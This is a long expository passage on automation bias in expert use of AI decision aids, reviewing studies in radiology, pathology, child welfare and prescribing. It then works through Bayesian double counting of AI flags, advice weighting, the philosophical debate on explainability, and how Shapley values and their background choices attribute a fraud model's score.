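*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest effects in recent medical work. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had actually chosen these ratings, making the first ten right and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

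| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers were wrong about four times in five, and even very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time. Inexperienced readers' accuracy was 60 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones. Part of that gap may come from right suggestions raising accuracy, but nobody read the images without a suggestion, so the size of each effect is unknown. If an inexperienced reader would have got 60% right alone, then right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40.

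The result is also limited because the suggestions were simulated. The researchers could attach a wrong rating to any image, but a real program makes its own kinds of mistake, which radiologists may find easier or harder to spot. The error rate of 12 in 40 was also far higher than a hospital would knowingly accept. If the inexperienced readers' accuracy after right suggestions and after wrong ones stayed the same at any error rate, they would get about 62% right with three suggestions in ten wrong, and about 77% with one in twenty wrong. But their accuracy might change, because readers who rarely see a mistake may check less. The ten right suggestions at the start could have had a similar effect by teaching the readers to trust the system.

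In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses and gives more weight to randomised trials with patients, whose results look much more favourable to AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the usual two readers. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%.

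MASAI also provides an indirect test for omission errors. If readers had overlooked many cancers because the program didn't flag them, more women in the AI group should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. This happened to 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. An interim analysis found the same rate of false positives, 1.5%, in both groups. The program may well have misled readers on particular films, but the results don't suggest that this outweighed its help. Since the trial compared whole screening procedures, it can't show how often a reader followed a wrong suggestion.

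Rosbach and colleagues used a real program, with real mistakes, in their pathology experiment. Their 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with the program's estimate. The program was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. It also displayed example images and marked the cells it had detected, so the experiment didn't strictly test a flag shown on its own.

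The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the tumour content needed for one kind of DNA test. In 560 assisted assessments, the experts switched from a right answer to the program's wrong one 38 times (about 7%) and from a wrong answer to its right one 29 times. By this count the program did slightly more harm than good, but it also brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, for example, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both can be true because an estimate can improve by several points without crossing 25%, or cross it by moving only a little.

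Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without it, at 19 in 280 each. In these cases, the final estimates were on average 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 points without it. With only 19 cases on each side and errors that varied widely, the researchers reported this difference without a statistical test. The experts also moved further towards the program's estimates under time pressure, and this difference was statistically significant.

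### Doctors whose patients contradict the label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers who follow a bad system eventually notice that its advice doesn't work, using two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

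The labels did not predict which patients would recover or which ones the drug would help. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Experiment and label | Share treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
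|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

When the drug worked, physicians denied it to many "low sensitivity" patients whom it would have helped just as much. On average, they rated the drug almost correctly for this group, so the label's effect on their beliefs showed up as an inflated rating for the other group. When the drug was useless, they overrated it for both groups. People often make this separate mistake when most patients get better anyway, and the label made it worse.

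Part of the problem is that the physicians' own decisions made the false label look true. In the first experiment, an average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, and about 19 of the 30 would recover. She treated about 17 of the others, and about 14 would recover. The label seemed to predict recovery only because she treated more of the patients who had it. To discover the error, she would have to compare only the treated patients in each group and notice that 70% recovered in both.

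This problem is harder for fraud analysts. An analyst who blocks a flagged payment may never find out whether it was genuine, so she may not learn when the classifier has flagged a payment wrongly.

The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no medical history to go on and weren't told whether anyone had validated the system. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the label may have been reasonable under these conditions, since doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This argument is more convincing for the first few patients than for the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments show that outcome feedback doesn't reliably correct a wrong label, but not how often doctors would be misled in a clinic, where they know the disease and can examine the patient.

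### Experts who override the machine

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better with a faulty system. They take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate, with the help of a program that scores each case from 1 to 20. A technical fault made the program miscalculate some scores for a time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

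The workers changed their behaviour when the county introduced the program. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score on the screen differed from what the program should have calculated, even where overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. The study is a valuable counterweight to the laboratory experiments because it examined real decisions by people who did the job every day. A correctly calculated score can also mislead, and the study doesn't show that the workers would have caught that.

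Doctors also correct machines in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in only about a quarter of cases, but 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

The more common complaint about drug-safety alerts is that doctors ignore them. These alerts appear when a doctor prescribes something that might interact with another drug or trigger an allergy. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. One cause is what researchers call alert fatigue, in which people who have seen many pointless alerts stop paying attention to any of them.

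A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are making mistakes. Suppose only five alerts in 100 call for changing the prescription. A doctor who overrides all 100 is right 95 times but misses every alert that mattered, while a doctor who overrides 95 may have dismissed only the useless ones. Their override rates are almost the same, so a hospital has to check which alerts its doctors overrode before it can call the result under-reliance.

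### Why experts follow some systems and resist others

False alarms explain part of the contrast between the pilots and the prescribing doctors. A pilot may go a whole career without seeing a false fire warning, while a doctor may dismiss several useless alerts in a morning. Pilots therefore reasonably learn to trust warnings and doctors to dismiss them, but these habits can lead a pilot to act on a rare false warning or a doctor to miss a rare alert that matters. Dixon, whose work Goddard cites, distinguishes how people respond when a system signals a problem from how they respond when it signals that all is well. Frequent false alarms should mostly weaken the response to alerts, while missed problems should make people less willing to accept silence as reassurance.

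The kind of false alarm matters as well as the number. Goddard cites Moberg's study of computer-aided detection, which found no automation bias, mainly because the program's false marks were unlike the mistakes human readers make, so readers could dismiss them fairly easily. The same number of false marks on spots that readers already find suspicious would probably have misled them more.

The child-welfare workers differed most clearly from the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues in their access to other information. The workers heard the allegations from the caller and could look up the family's records, so an odd score could conflict with something they already knew. The physicians had only a label until they learned the outcome. This comparison is only suggestive, since the studies also differed in task, setting and profession, but it fits Lyell and Coiera's finding that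 people follow wrong output where checking it is hard. An analyst who can see a customer's past orders from abroad has a similar advantage over one who sees only the score.

Experience makes experts less likely to follow wrong advice, but even very experienced ones sometimes do. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. The pathologists were grouped into four bands by years of experience, and each step up was associated with a slightly smaller shift towards the program's estimate, though Rosbach and colleagues note that experienced people may also make too little use of good advice. Goddard likewise found that people with little experience of a task tend to be misled more often, although in one study they gained the most from the computer overall.

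As people gain experience with a particular machine, as distinct from the task, they may monitor it less well. Bailey found this in a study that Goddard cites. Long use may also weaken the skill a reviewer needs to catch the machine's errors. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which, when doctors worked without AI, their detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI had become routine. This single study had no control group, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

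The evidence on workload is the least consistent. The pathologists relied on the machine more under time pressure, but the electronic prescribing experiment mentioned earlier also varied the complexity of the task and interrupted some participants, and neither affected automation bias. In a study by Xu, harder trials improved performance, perhaps because they led people to inspect the data more closely. A ten-second countdown may also simulate a busy day poorly. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel pressed by the number of cases waiting, which leaves them free to decide where to spend their time. They can take longer over a case if something makes them doubt it.

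## Why a flag without reasons is hard to weigh

An expert who takes a flag seriously still has to decide how far it should change her mind. That depends partly on the program's accuracy and partly on how much of the evidence behind the flag she has already taken into account. If the flag comes without reasons, she can't tell how much of that evidence is new to her.

### Two right answers to the same flag

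Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the difficulty precise. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the thing is true than if it is false.

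Suppose half of the patients whose X-rays a radiologist reads have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 1 before she looks. Her finding in one patient is three times as common in people without pneumonia as in people with it. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, so the odds fall to 1 to 3 and the probability of pneumonia is 25%. Then a program flags the patient. It flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, so the flag has a likelihood ratio of 6.

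If the flag is based on separate evidence, she should multiply again. The odds become 1/3 × 6 = 2, which is a probability of 67%. "Separate" here means that her findings and the flag are unrelated among patients who have pneumonia, and also among those who don't. A program that used a blood test she hadn't seen might come close to this.

Now suppose the program reacts only to a shadow in the lower left lung, which the radiologist also saw. On its own, the shadow has a likelihood ratio of 6. But the same shadow appears on a film from three years ago and the patient has no fever, and together these facts have a ratio of 1/18. Her 1/3 was the product, 6 × 1/18. The flag indicates only the shadow, which she has already counted, so the probability should stay at 25%. If she multiplies by 6 anyway, she counts the shadow twice, gets 6 × 6 × 1/18 = 2, and ends up at 67% again.

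The same calculation is right for one patient and badly wrong for the other. Many real flags probably fall between these two cases. If, after she has allowed for everything she saw, the flag is still twice as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, the right answer is 40%.

Even an expert with no bias has this problem. If half of the flags she gets in such cases rest on separate evidence and half rest only on the shadow, about 46% of the patients have pneumonia, and 46% is the best single estimate she can give. That estimate is too low for the patients whose flags rest on separate evidence and too high for the others.

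The program's published accuracy doesn't help an expert weigh a flag, because the 60% and the 10% are the same in both cases. Access to its code may not help either. Hildt repeats Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity caused by secrecy, by the user's lack of technical training, and by the model's complexity. Disclosure could remove the first kind and training the second. On the third, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) point out in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* that an engineer can trace every calculation in a neural network from input to output and still be unable to say in ordinary language what the network reacted to.

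The flags may have mostly repeated what the Copenhagen dispatchers had already heard, since the program and the dispatchers worked from the same phone calls. Hildt reports that in the trial of live alerts, the two missed the same patients, though the program missed fewer. The program picked up something extra in some calls, but a dispatcher who had already judged a call could not tell whether the program had done so in that one.

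### Radiologists who count the X-ray twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of how experts handle overlapping evidence, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists judged chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each possible finding, they estimated its probability and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether to treat or follow up.

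Every radiologist read X-rays with four sets of information: the image alone, the image with the patient's clinical history, the image with a program's predictions, and all three together. The program was CheXpert, a neural network that uses only the image to give a probability for each finding. Most of the medical conditions involved have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

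To compare answers with and without the predictions, the researchers had one group of 33 read each of 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Another 35 read 50 patients first without the predictions and then with them. The other 159 never saw a patient twice.

The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the program's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve. Seeing the clinical history, which the program had never used, reduced their errors by 4%. Paying some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

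The flat average combined gains and losses. The predictions helped when the program gave a disease a very low probability, and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was there.

These losses are more useful than the average for working out what went wrong. Someone who weighs new information correctly can't expect to do worse for having it. Nor can someone whose only mistake is giving it too little weight, because she moves her judgement in the right direction but not far enough. Double counting can explain the losses, because it can move a person's judgement too far.

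Agarwal and colleagues fitted the radiologists' answers to an equation that extends Bayes' rule:

log odds with the prediction = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the prediction + *d* × log odds without it

A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and calculates the likelihood ratio given everything she has already seen. The researchers compared versions of the equation whose ratio accounted for the radiologist's own reading with a version whose ratio ignored it. The version that ignored it fitted far better, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. The radiologists treated the prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, and gave it only about a quarter of the weight that would have been correct if it were independent.

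Applying these weights to the pneumonia patient shows how both mistakes can occur together:

| What the flag rests on | Correct answer | Full weight, overlap ignored | Radiologists' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | 67% | 67% | 38% |
| Partly the same evidence | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| Only the shadow she has weighed | 25% | 67% | 38% |

A radiologist who uses these weights ends up at 38% every time. She adjusts too little when the flag is new evidence and too much when it isn't. If a hospital told her to trust the program more, it would fix the first error but worsen the second.

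Ignoring the overlap can even make her change her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the program normally gives films with a certain shadow 60%, but gives this one 30%. If 30% is well above the average for all patients, it looks like evidence of disease, but it is reassuring for a patient with that shadow. When the program's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas a correct reasoner would have lowered them.

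The double-counting result assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reports capture whatever her reading has in common with the program's. If she noticed something on the film that her numbers don't reflect, the calculation of the correct answer is wrong. The researchers also hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance. The finding that predictions made some groups of judgements worse doesn't depend on that assumption, and it held up under several other definitions of the right diagnosis. But it is an average, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the program.

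The radiologists may have given the program so little weight because they overrated their own accuracy. They don't seem to have distrusted the program, since only 16% of them called it inaccurate in a survey afterwards. In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), people also responded too weakly to confident AI predictions, mostly because they overrated their own accuracy and less because they underrated the AI's. That task was quite different from the radiologists', though.

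### Giving advice the same weight every time

Reviewers can make a similar mistake when the answer is a quantity. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) describe what they call naïve advice weighting. People average their own estimate with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

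Suppose a shop manager knows that a festival next weekend will add 40 to cold drink sales. Without the festival she would have forecast 90, so she forecasts 130. An algorithm that has no data on festivals forecasts 100. If its forecast for an ordinary weekend is sound, the right answer is 100 + 40 = 140, but averaging the two forecasts gives 115. The weekend after, with no festival, she forecasts 90 and the algorithm forecasts 100. She should accept the 100, but averaging gives 95. Averaging makes her rely too much on the algorithm on the festival weekend, when she has information it lacks, and too little on the weekend after.

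In an online experiment, participants who could see an algorithm's predictions forecast demand for 20 products. They tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they steered people away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only because of their private information, and error fell by 34%.

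Naming the inputs helps a good deal, at least with forecasts like these. But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study still double-counted, even after being told that the program used only the X-ray and seeing 50 example cases with its output. One likely reason is the kind of knowledge involved. A festival is a single fact, and the manager can see that it isn't on the list of inputs. An X-ray holds many details, and a radiologist who knows that the program used the film still doesn't know which of them affected its output. The participants and tasks also differed, so this comparison can't establish the reason.

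If a fraud analyst learns that the model uses the delivery address, the time and the buyer's country, she knows that a phone call to the customer would be new evidence. But she still doesn't know whether the 0.80 score came from the new address, which she has already attributed to a present for the buyer's sister.

### When the tool and the doctor disagree

Laboratory participants have to give an answer for every case, but hospital radiologists can also ignore a tool. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a field study of three departments at a major American hospital, where radiologists used AI tools to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer and determine the age of children's bones.

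In all three departments, the tools often gave results that differed from the radiologist's first judgement, without giving reasons. These disagreements left the radiologists less certain. Only those who diagnosed lung cancer consistently used the tool's results in their final judgements. They worked to find ways to relate its results to what they knew, which Lebovitz and colleagues call AI interrogation. The radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this, and they didn't make the tools' results part of their reasoning.

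In the pneumonia example, a radiologist who interrogates a flag is trying to find out for herself whether it is based on anything new. She looks at the film again for what could have caused the flag. If she finds only the shadow she had already seen, she has a reason to stay near 25%. If she finds a faint patch that she had overlooked, she has a reason to change her estimate. She can't be sure that the program reacted to the same patch, but the patch is itself evidence.

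This interrogation takes time, which the tools are often supposed to save. The study also doesn't show that it made the lung radiologists' diagnoses more accurate. It covers one hospital, and the departments had different tools and did different work, so the habit may have come more from the task than from the radiologists' attitudes.

### Other ways a bare flag changes a decision

The discussion so far treats the flag as evidence that the expert weighs, well or badly. A flag can also change her decision without her weighing it, and a study that records only her final answer can't show which happened.

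A score may act as an anchor, pulling later estimates towards it even if it carries no information. An analyst who sees 0.80 might start there, adjust downwards and stop too soon. The cleanest test would be to show her a number she knows is random. If her estimate still moves towards it, she is anchoring rather than weighing evidence. Agarwal and colleagues checked for a lasting version of this effect and found that predictions radiologists had seen in a session at least two weeks earlier didn't pull their later estimates.

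A flag that marks a place also directs attention. A box around part of a scan makes the radiologist look there, which helps if the cancer is inside the box and may hurt if it is elsewhere. Experts can miss things they aren't looking for. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites research in which experience did not protect radiologists from missing clinically relevant findings in this way. An eye tracker could detect the box's effect, since the radiologist would look at the marked region sooner or for longer and at other regions less. A flag on the whole case shouldn't draw her gaze to any particular spot.

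Or the flag may end the search early. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding a first. An analyst might see the score, find the new address, decide that the address explains the score and close the file before reaching the customer's earlier orders. The order in which she looks at things may not change, so the evidence of this effect would be that she stops sooner and misses whatever comes late in the file. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment spent on average about 4% more time on a patient when they had the program's predictions. This is evidence against a general habit of stopping early in that experiment, although the average could include shorter searches on some films.

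The fourth possibility is that the flag changes how bad a mistake would be for her. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their main example is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. If she releases him against the program's recommendation and he commits a crime, she suffers more than if the program had recommended release. She might face an audit or a public outcry, or she might feel the loss more keenly because she compares the outcome with what would have happened had she followed the advice.

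The same reasoning applies to the fraud analyst. If a wrong block costs the shop 1 and a missed fraud costs it 4, the threshold for blocking is, as before, a 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20% chance of fraud. Suppose that missing a *flagged* fraud would also get her into trouble with her manager, and that she minds this as much as a further loss of 5. Her own threshold for flagged payments is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5) = 10%. She therefore blocks a flagged payment that she thinks has a 15% chance of being fraud, although the shop would do better if she let it through.

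The effect can also run the other way. If wrongly blocking a payment that the model had cleared carried the same extra cost of 5, her threshold for those payments would rise to (1 + 5) ÷ (1 + 5 + 4) = 60%, and she would let through a payment she thought had a 50% chance of being fraud. In both cases, her belief about the payment may be accurate. Teaching her about probability wouldn't change what she does, because she is responding sensibly to the costs she faces. But the shop benefits less from her private knowledge, because her decisions depend less on what she has seen for herself.

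Experts may be reluctant to overrule a machine even when they face no formal penalty for doing so. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department whose hospital has told her that its diagnostic system is better than the average cardiologist. They suggest that overruling it might feel much like overruling a senior colleague who had given advice by phone. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright's study of real bail decisions, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

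A researcher can distinguish this route from the others by asking analysts for both a probability and a decision. If the flag changes an analyst's decision from approving to blocking without changing her estimate of 15%, it has changed the consequences she expects from each choice. The researcher can also promise some analysts that nobody will check which flags they overruled. If these analysts overrule more flags than their colleagues while giving the same probabilities, fear of the consequences was influencing their colleagues' decisions.

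Agarwal's radiologists gave both answers and changed their probability estimates, so costs alone can't explain their behaviour. They lowered their estimates when the program was confident that a disease was absent, which doesn't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that fear of liability might make radiologists willing to raise an estimate but not lower it.

McLaughlin and Spiess conclude from their model that a program should sometimes make no recommendation. When its prediction is uncertain, a recommendation gives the person little information but still attaches an extra penalty to one of her two options. Withholding the recommendation loses that information but leaves her free to use her own. This result is theoretical and depends on the size of the penalty. In later work, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) compared recommendation algorithms in an online experiment that simulated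 hiring, and they argue that their approach can explain which ones performed better.

### Is proven reliability enough?

Philosophers have argued over whether a doctor may rely on a flag that nobody can explain to her. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens compare a doctor who disagrees with a classifier to one who disagrees with an equally competent colleague. Colleagues can ask each other for their reasons, but the doctor can't ask the classifier, so she has to respond knowing only that its output differs from her judgement.

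One well-known proposal for disagreements between peers is to give both opinions equal weight. Based on the flag alone, the probability of pneumonia would be 86% (odds of 6 to 1). The radiologist puts it at 25%, so equal weighting gives about 55%. That is too low if the flag rests on separate evidence, when the answer is 67%, and much too high if it rests on the shadow the radiologist has already counted, when the answer is 25%. A human colleague could say in one sentence whether their opinion rests on the shadow. Grote and Berens are therefore right about what the doctor lacks, and averaging the two opinions is a poor substitute for it. The doctor and the program also may not be peers, since the program is more accurate than 78% of radiologists.

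London argues that rigorous testing can be a better guide than an explanation. This argument works well if the doctor is deciding whether to defer to the program entirely, because testing shows which of them makes fewer mistakes and she needs no reasons to act on that. It works less well if she is supposed to combine the flag with her own findings. A drug trial shows how patients fare on a drug, and a doctor can use the drug without having to combine it with her own opinion. The program's test results give the radiologist the likelihood ratio of 6, but they don't show whether she should use it alongside her own findings.

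Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a similar view, which they call computational reliabilism. They hold that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm reliably produces true results, and that people can establish this through validation, track record and expert scrutiny without understanding how it reached any particular output. They add that a justified belief in the result isn't enough to justify acting on it. But their view still leaves open what the radiologist should believe when her own evidence conflicts with the result.

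Defenders of reliability can reply that the hospital could collect flagged films for which the radiologist's own estimate was about 25%, and find out how many of those patients had pneumonia. If 67% did, she should move her estimate to 67%, and if 25% did, she should ignore the flag. They seem to be right that nobody would have to explain the flag, because the Bayesian calculation requires a number, and a reason is only one way of getting it.

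The number is hard to get, though. For many similar patients, the hospital would need both the true diagnosis and the radiologist's opinion from before she saw the flag. Agarwal and colleagues used 11,420 paired judgements, and had to rely on their panel of specialists for the diagnoses. A new version of the program could make the figures out of date.

For some tasks, combining the expert's judgement with the program's may not be worth the effort. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how well someone would do by combining each radiologist's reading with the program's prediction in the best possible way. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this ideal combination scored 0.88 and the program alone scored 0.85. A hospital that followed the program alone would therefore do only slightly worse than the ideal, which is about the strongest evidence for London's side. Agarwal and colleagues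 conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the two better, most cases should go either to the program or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. The loss from following the program alone would be larger in tasks where the expert knows much more that the program doesn't.

*Critical Engagement* (2025) disagrees with London. It argues that doctors should be able to understand how a model reached its recommendation so that they can decide whether to change their own judgement, and that doing this also makes them better doctors. The pneumonia example shows when the first part of this argument holds. Suppose the hospital has run its test and found that 46% of flagged patients in cases like the radiologist's have pneumonia, because half of the flags rest on separate evidence and half repeat the shadow. If treatment is worthwhile above 40%, she treats everyone, including the half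 whose real chance is 25%. An explanation that correctly identified the shadow as the cause of a flag would let her spare those patients unnecessary treatment. An explanation that listed "features consistent with pneumonia" would leave her estimate at 46%.

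## How Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs

The radiologist in the pneumonia example could have weighed the flag correctly if she had known that it came from the shadow. For models that use tables of data, such as the shop's fraud model, developers often try to provide this kind of information with Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who had earned them together. To explain a prediction, the method treats the model's inputs, or features, as the players and its score as the winnings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) developed the method into SHAP, now a widely used family of methods and software.

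### Two features and one score

Suppose a fraud model uses only two features, whether the payment comes from a new device and whether the amount is large. It gives the four possible kinds of payment these scores:

| Device | Amount | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Small | 0.10 |
| New | Small | 0.30 |
| Known | Large | 0.20 |
| New | Large | 0.80 |

The model flags a large payment from a new device with a score of 0.80, and the analyst wants to know how much each feature contributed. An ordinary payment, with a small amount and a known device, scores 0.10, so the difference to divide between the two features is 0.70. She can change the ordinary payment into the flagged one a feature at a time and record how much the score moves at each step, but each feature's contribution then depends on which one she changes first. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over all possible orders.

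| Order | Added by the new device | Added by the large amount |
|---|---|---|
| Device first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Amount first | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The Shapley values are 0.40 for the device and 0.30 for the amount, which add up to 0.70. SHAP software usually draws them as bars.

A new device alone adds only 0.20, and a large amount alone only 0.10. The remaining 0.40, more than half of the total, appears only when the two occur together, and the averaging gives half of it to each feature. The analyst might therefore think from the bars that each feature is quite suspicious by itself. A different model that scored the four payments 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.80 would produce the same two bars, although in that model the effects of the two features add up.

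*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the extreme example of a model that multiplies independent features that each average zero. If two features have values of 10 and 1, the score is 10 and each feature gets a Shapley value of 5. They would still get equal shares if the values were 1,000 and 1.

### The formula and its properties

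For a model with *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (*n* − |S| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S)]

S is any group of features without *i*, and |S| is the number of features in it. *v*(S) is the model's expected score when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in the expected score from adding *i* to S.

The first bracket is the weight of that change. The features can be added in *n*! orders, where *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. The features in S can be arranged before *i* in |S|! orders, and the remaining features can follow in (*n* − |S| − 1)! orders. The weight is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. The Σ adds up the weighted changes for every possible group, including the empty one. With two features, both groups have a weight of ½, which gives the averages above.

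Shapley values have three properties that make them attractive as explanations:

- Efficiency means that the values add up to the difference between the score and *v*(∅), the expected score when no features are known. In the example, this is 0.80 − 0.10.
- Symmetry means that two features get the same value if they change the score equally whichever group they join.
- The dummy property means that a feature gets zero if it never changes the score of any group.

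Only the Shapley value has all three properties and a fourth, additivity. Additivity means that if one model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, each feature's value is the sum of its values for those two models. Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from slightly different conditions. One of these is consistency, which means that a feature's value can't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every group. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness from conditions that include a restricted form of symmetry.

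This uniqueness is a weaker argument for Shapley values than it may seem. Kumar and colleagues quote two game theorists who consider additivity mathematically convenient but far more open to objection than symmetry and the dummy property. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) also attributes some of the lost information to linearity, a more general form of additivity. It proves that with three or more players, a game can change in a way that alters the best order for adding them but leaves every Shapley value the same. Another weakness is that the proofs take *v* as given, so someone still has to decide what the model's score is when a feature is absent.

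### Choosing the background

A fraud model usually needs a value for every feature, so the software can't leave one out. It fills in the missing values from a set of reference cases called the background distribution. In the example, the background was a single ordinary payment. Suppose instead that half of the reference payments come from new devices, and all of them are still for small amounts. The software takes some features from the flagged payment, fills in the others from each reference payment, and averages the model's scores.

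| Taken from the flagged payment | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.30 | 0.20 |
| New device | Every filled-in amount is small | 0.30 |
| Large amount | ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Both | Nothing to fill in | 0.80 |

If the device comes first, it adds 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, and the amount then adds 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. If the amount comes first, it adds 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, and the device then adds 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The device's value is (0.10 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.20, and the amount's is (0.50 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.40. The two values add up to 0.60, which is 0.80 − 0.20.

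The device was the more important feature before, and now the amount is, although the model and the payment haven't changed. Both sets of values are correct, but the original set explains why the payment scored higher than an ordinary one, while the new set explains why it scored higher than a mixture in which new devices are common. A new device does less to set the payment apart from that mixture. An analyst who doesn't know the background can't tell which comparison the bars show.

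Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, who tried eight variants of Shapley values with fraud analysts and other participants, list several kinds of background. Three are especially important:

- A fixed background is a single reference case, such as the ordinary payment. It is quick to use, but the values depend heavily on which case the developer picks.
- A marginal background fills in the missing features from all the reference cases, whether or not those cases resemble the flagged one. The calculation above used this kind.
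- A conditional background fills them in only from reference cases that match the flagged one on the features already known.

Marginal and conditional backgrounds give different results when features are related. Suppose a model scores payments from known devices 0.10 and payments from new devices 0.50. It also receives the version of the shop's app, which never affects the score. Half of the reference payments come from new devices with the latest version, and the other half come from known devices with an old version. The average score is 0.30, so a payment from a new device with the latest version has 0.20 to divide between the two inputs.

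With a marginal background, the device gets the whole 0.20 and the version gets nothing. With a conditional background, knowing that the app is the latest version implies that the device is new. Whichever feature comes first therefore raises the expected score to 0.50, so each gets 0.10. The version receives half the credit even though changing it would never change the score.

The marginal calculation has a different flaw. It fills in the app version independently of the device, so the software has to score payments that don't exist in the data, those from known devices with the latest app. That does no harm here, but a more complex model could give such payments strange scores, which would affect the bars.

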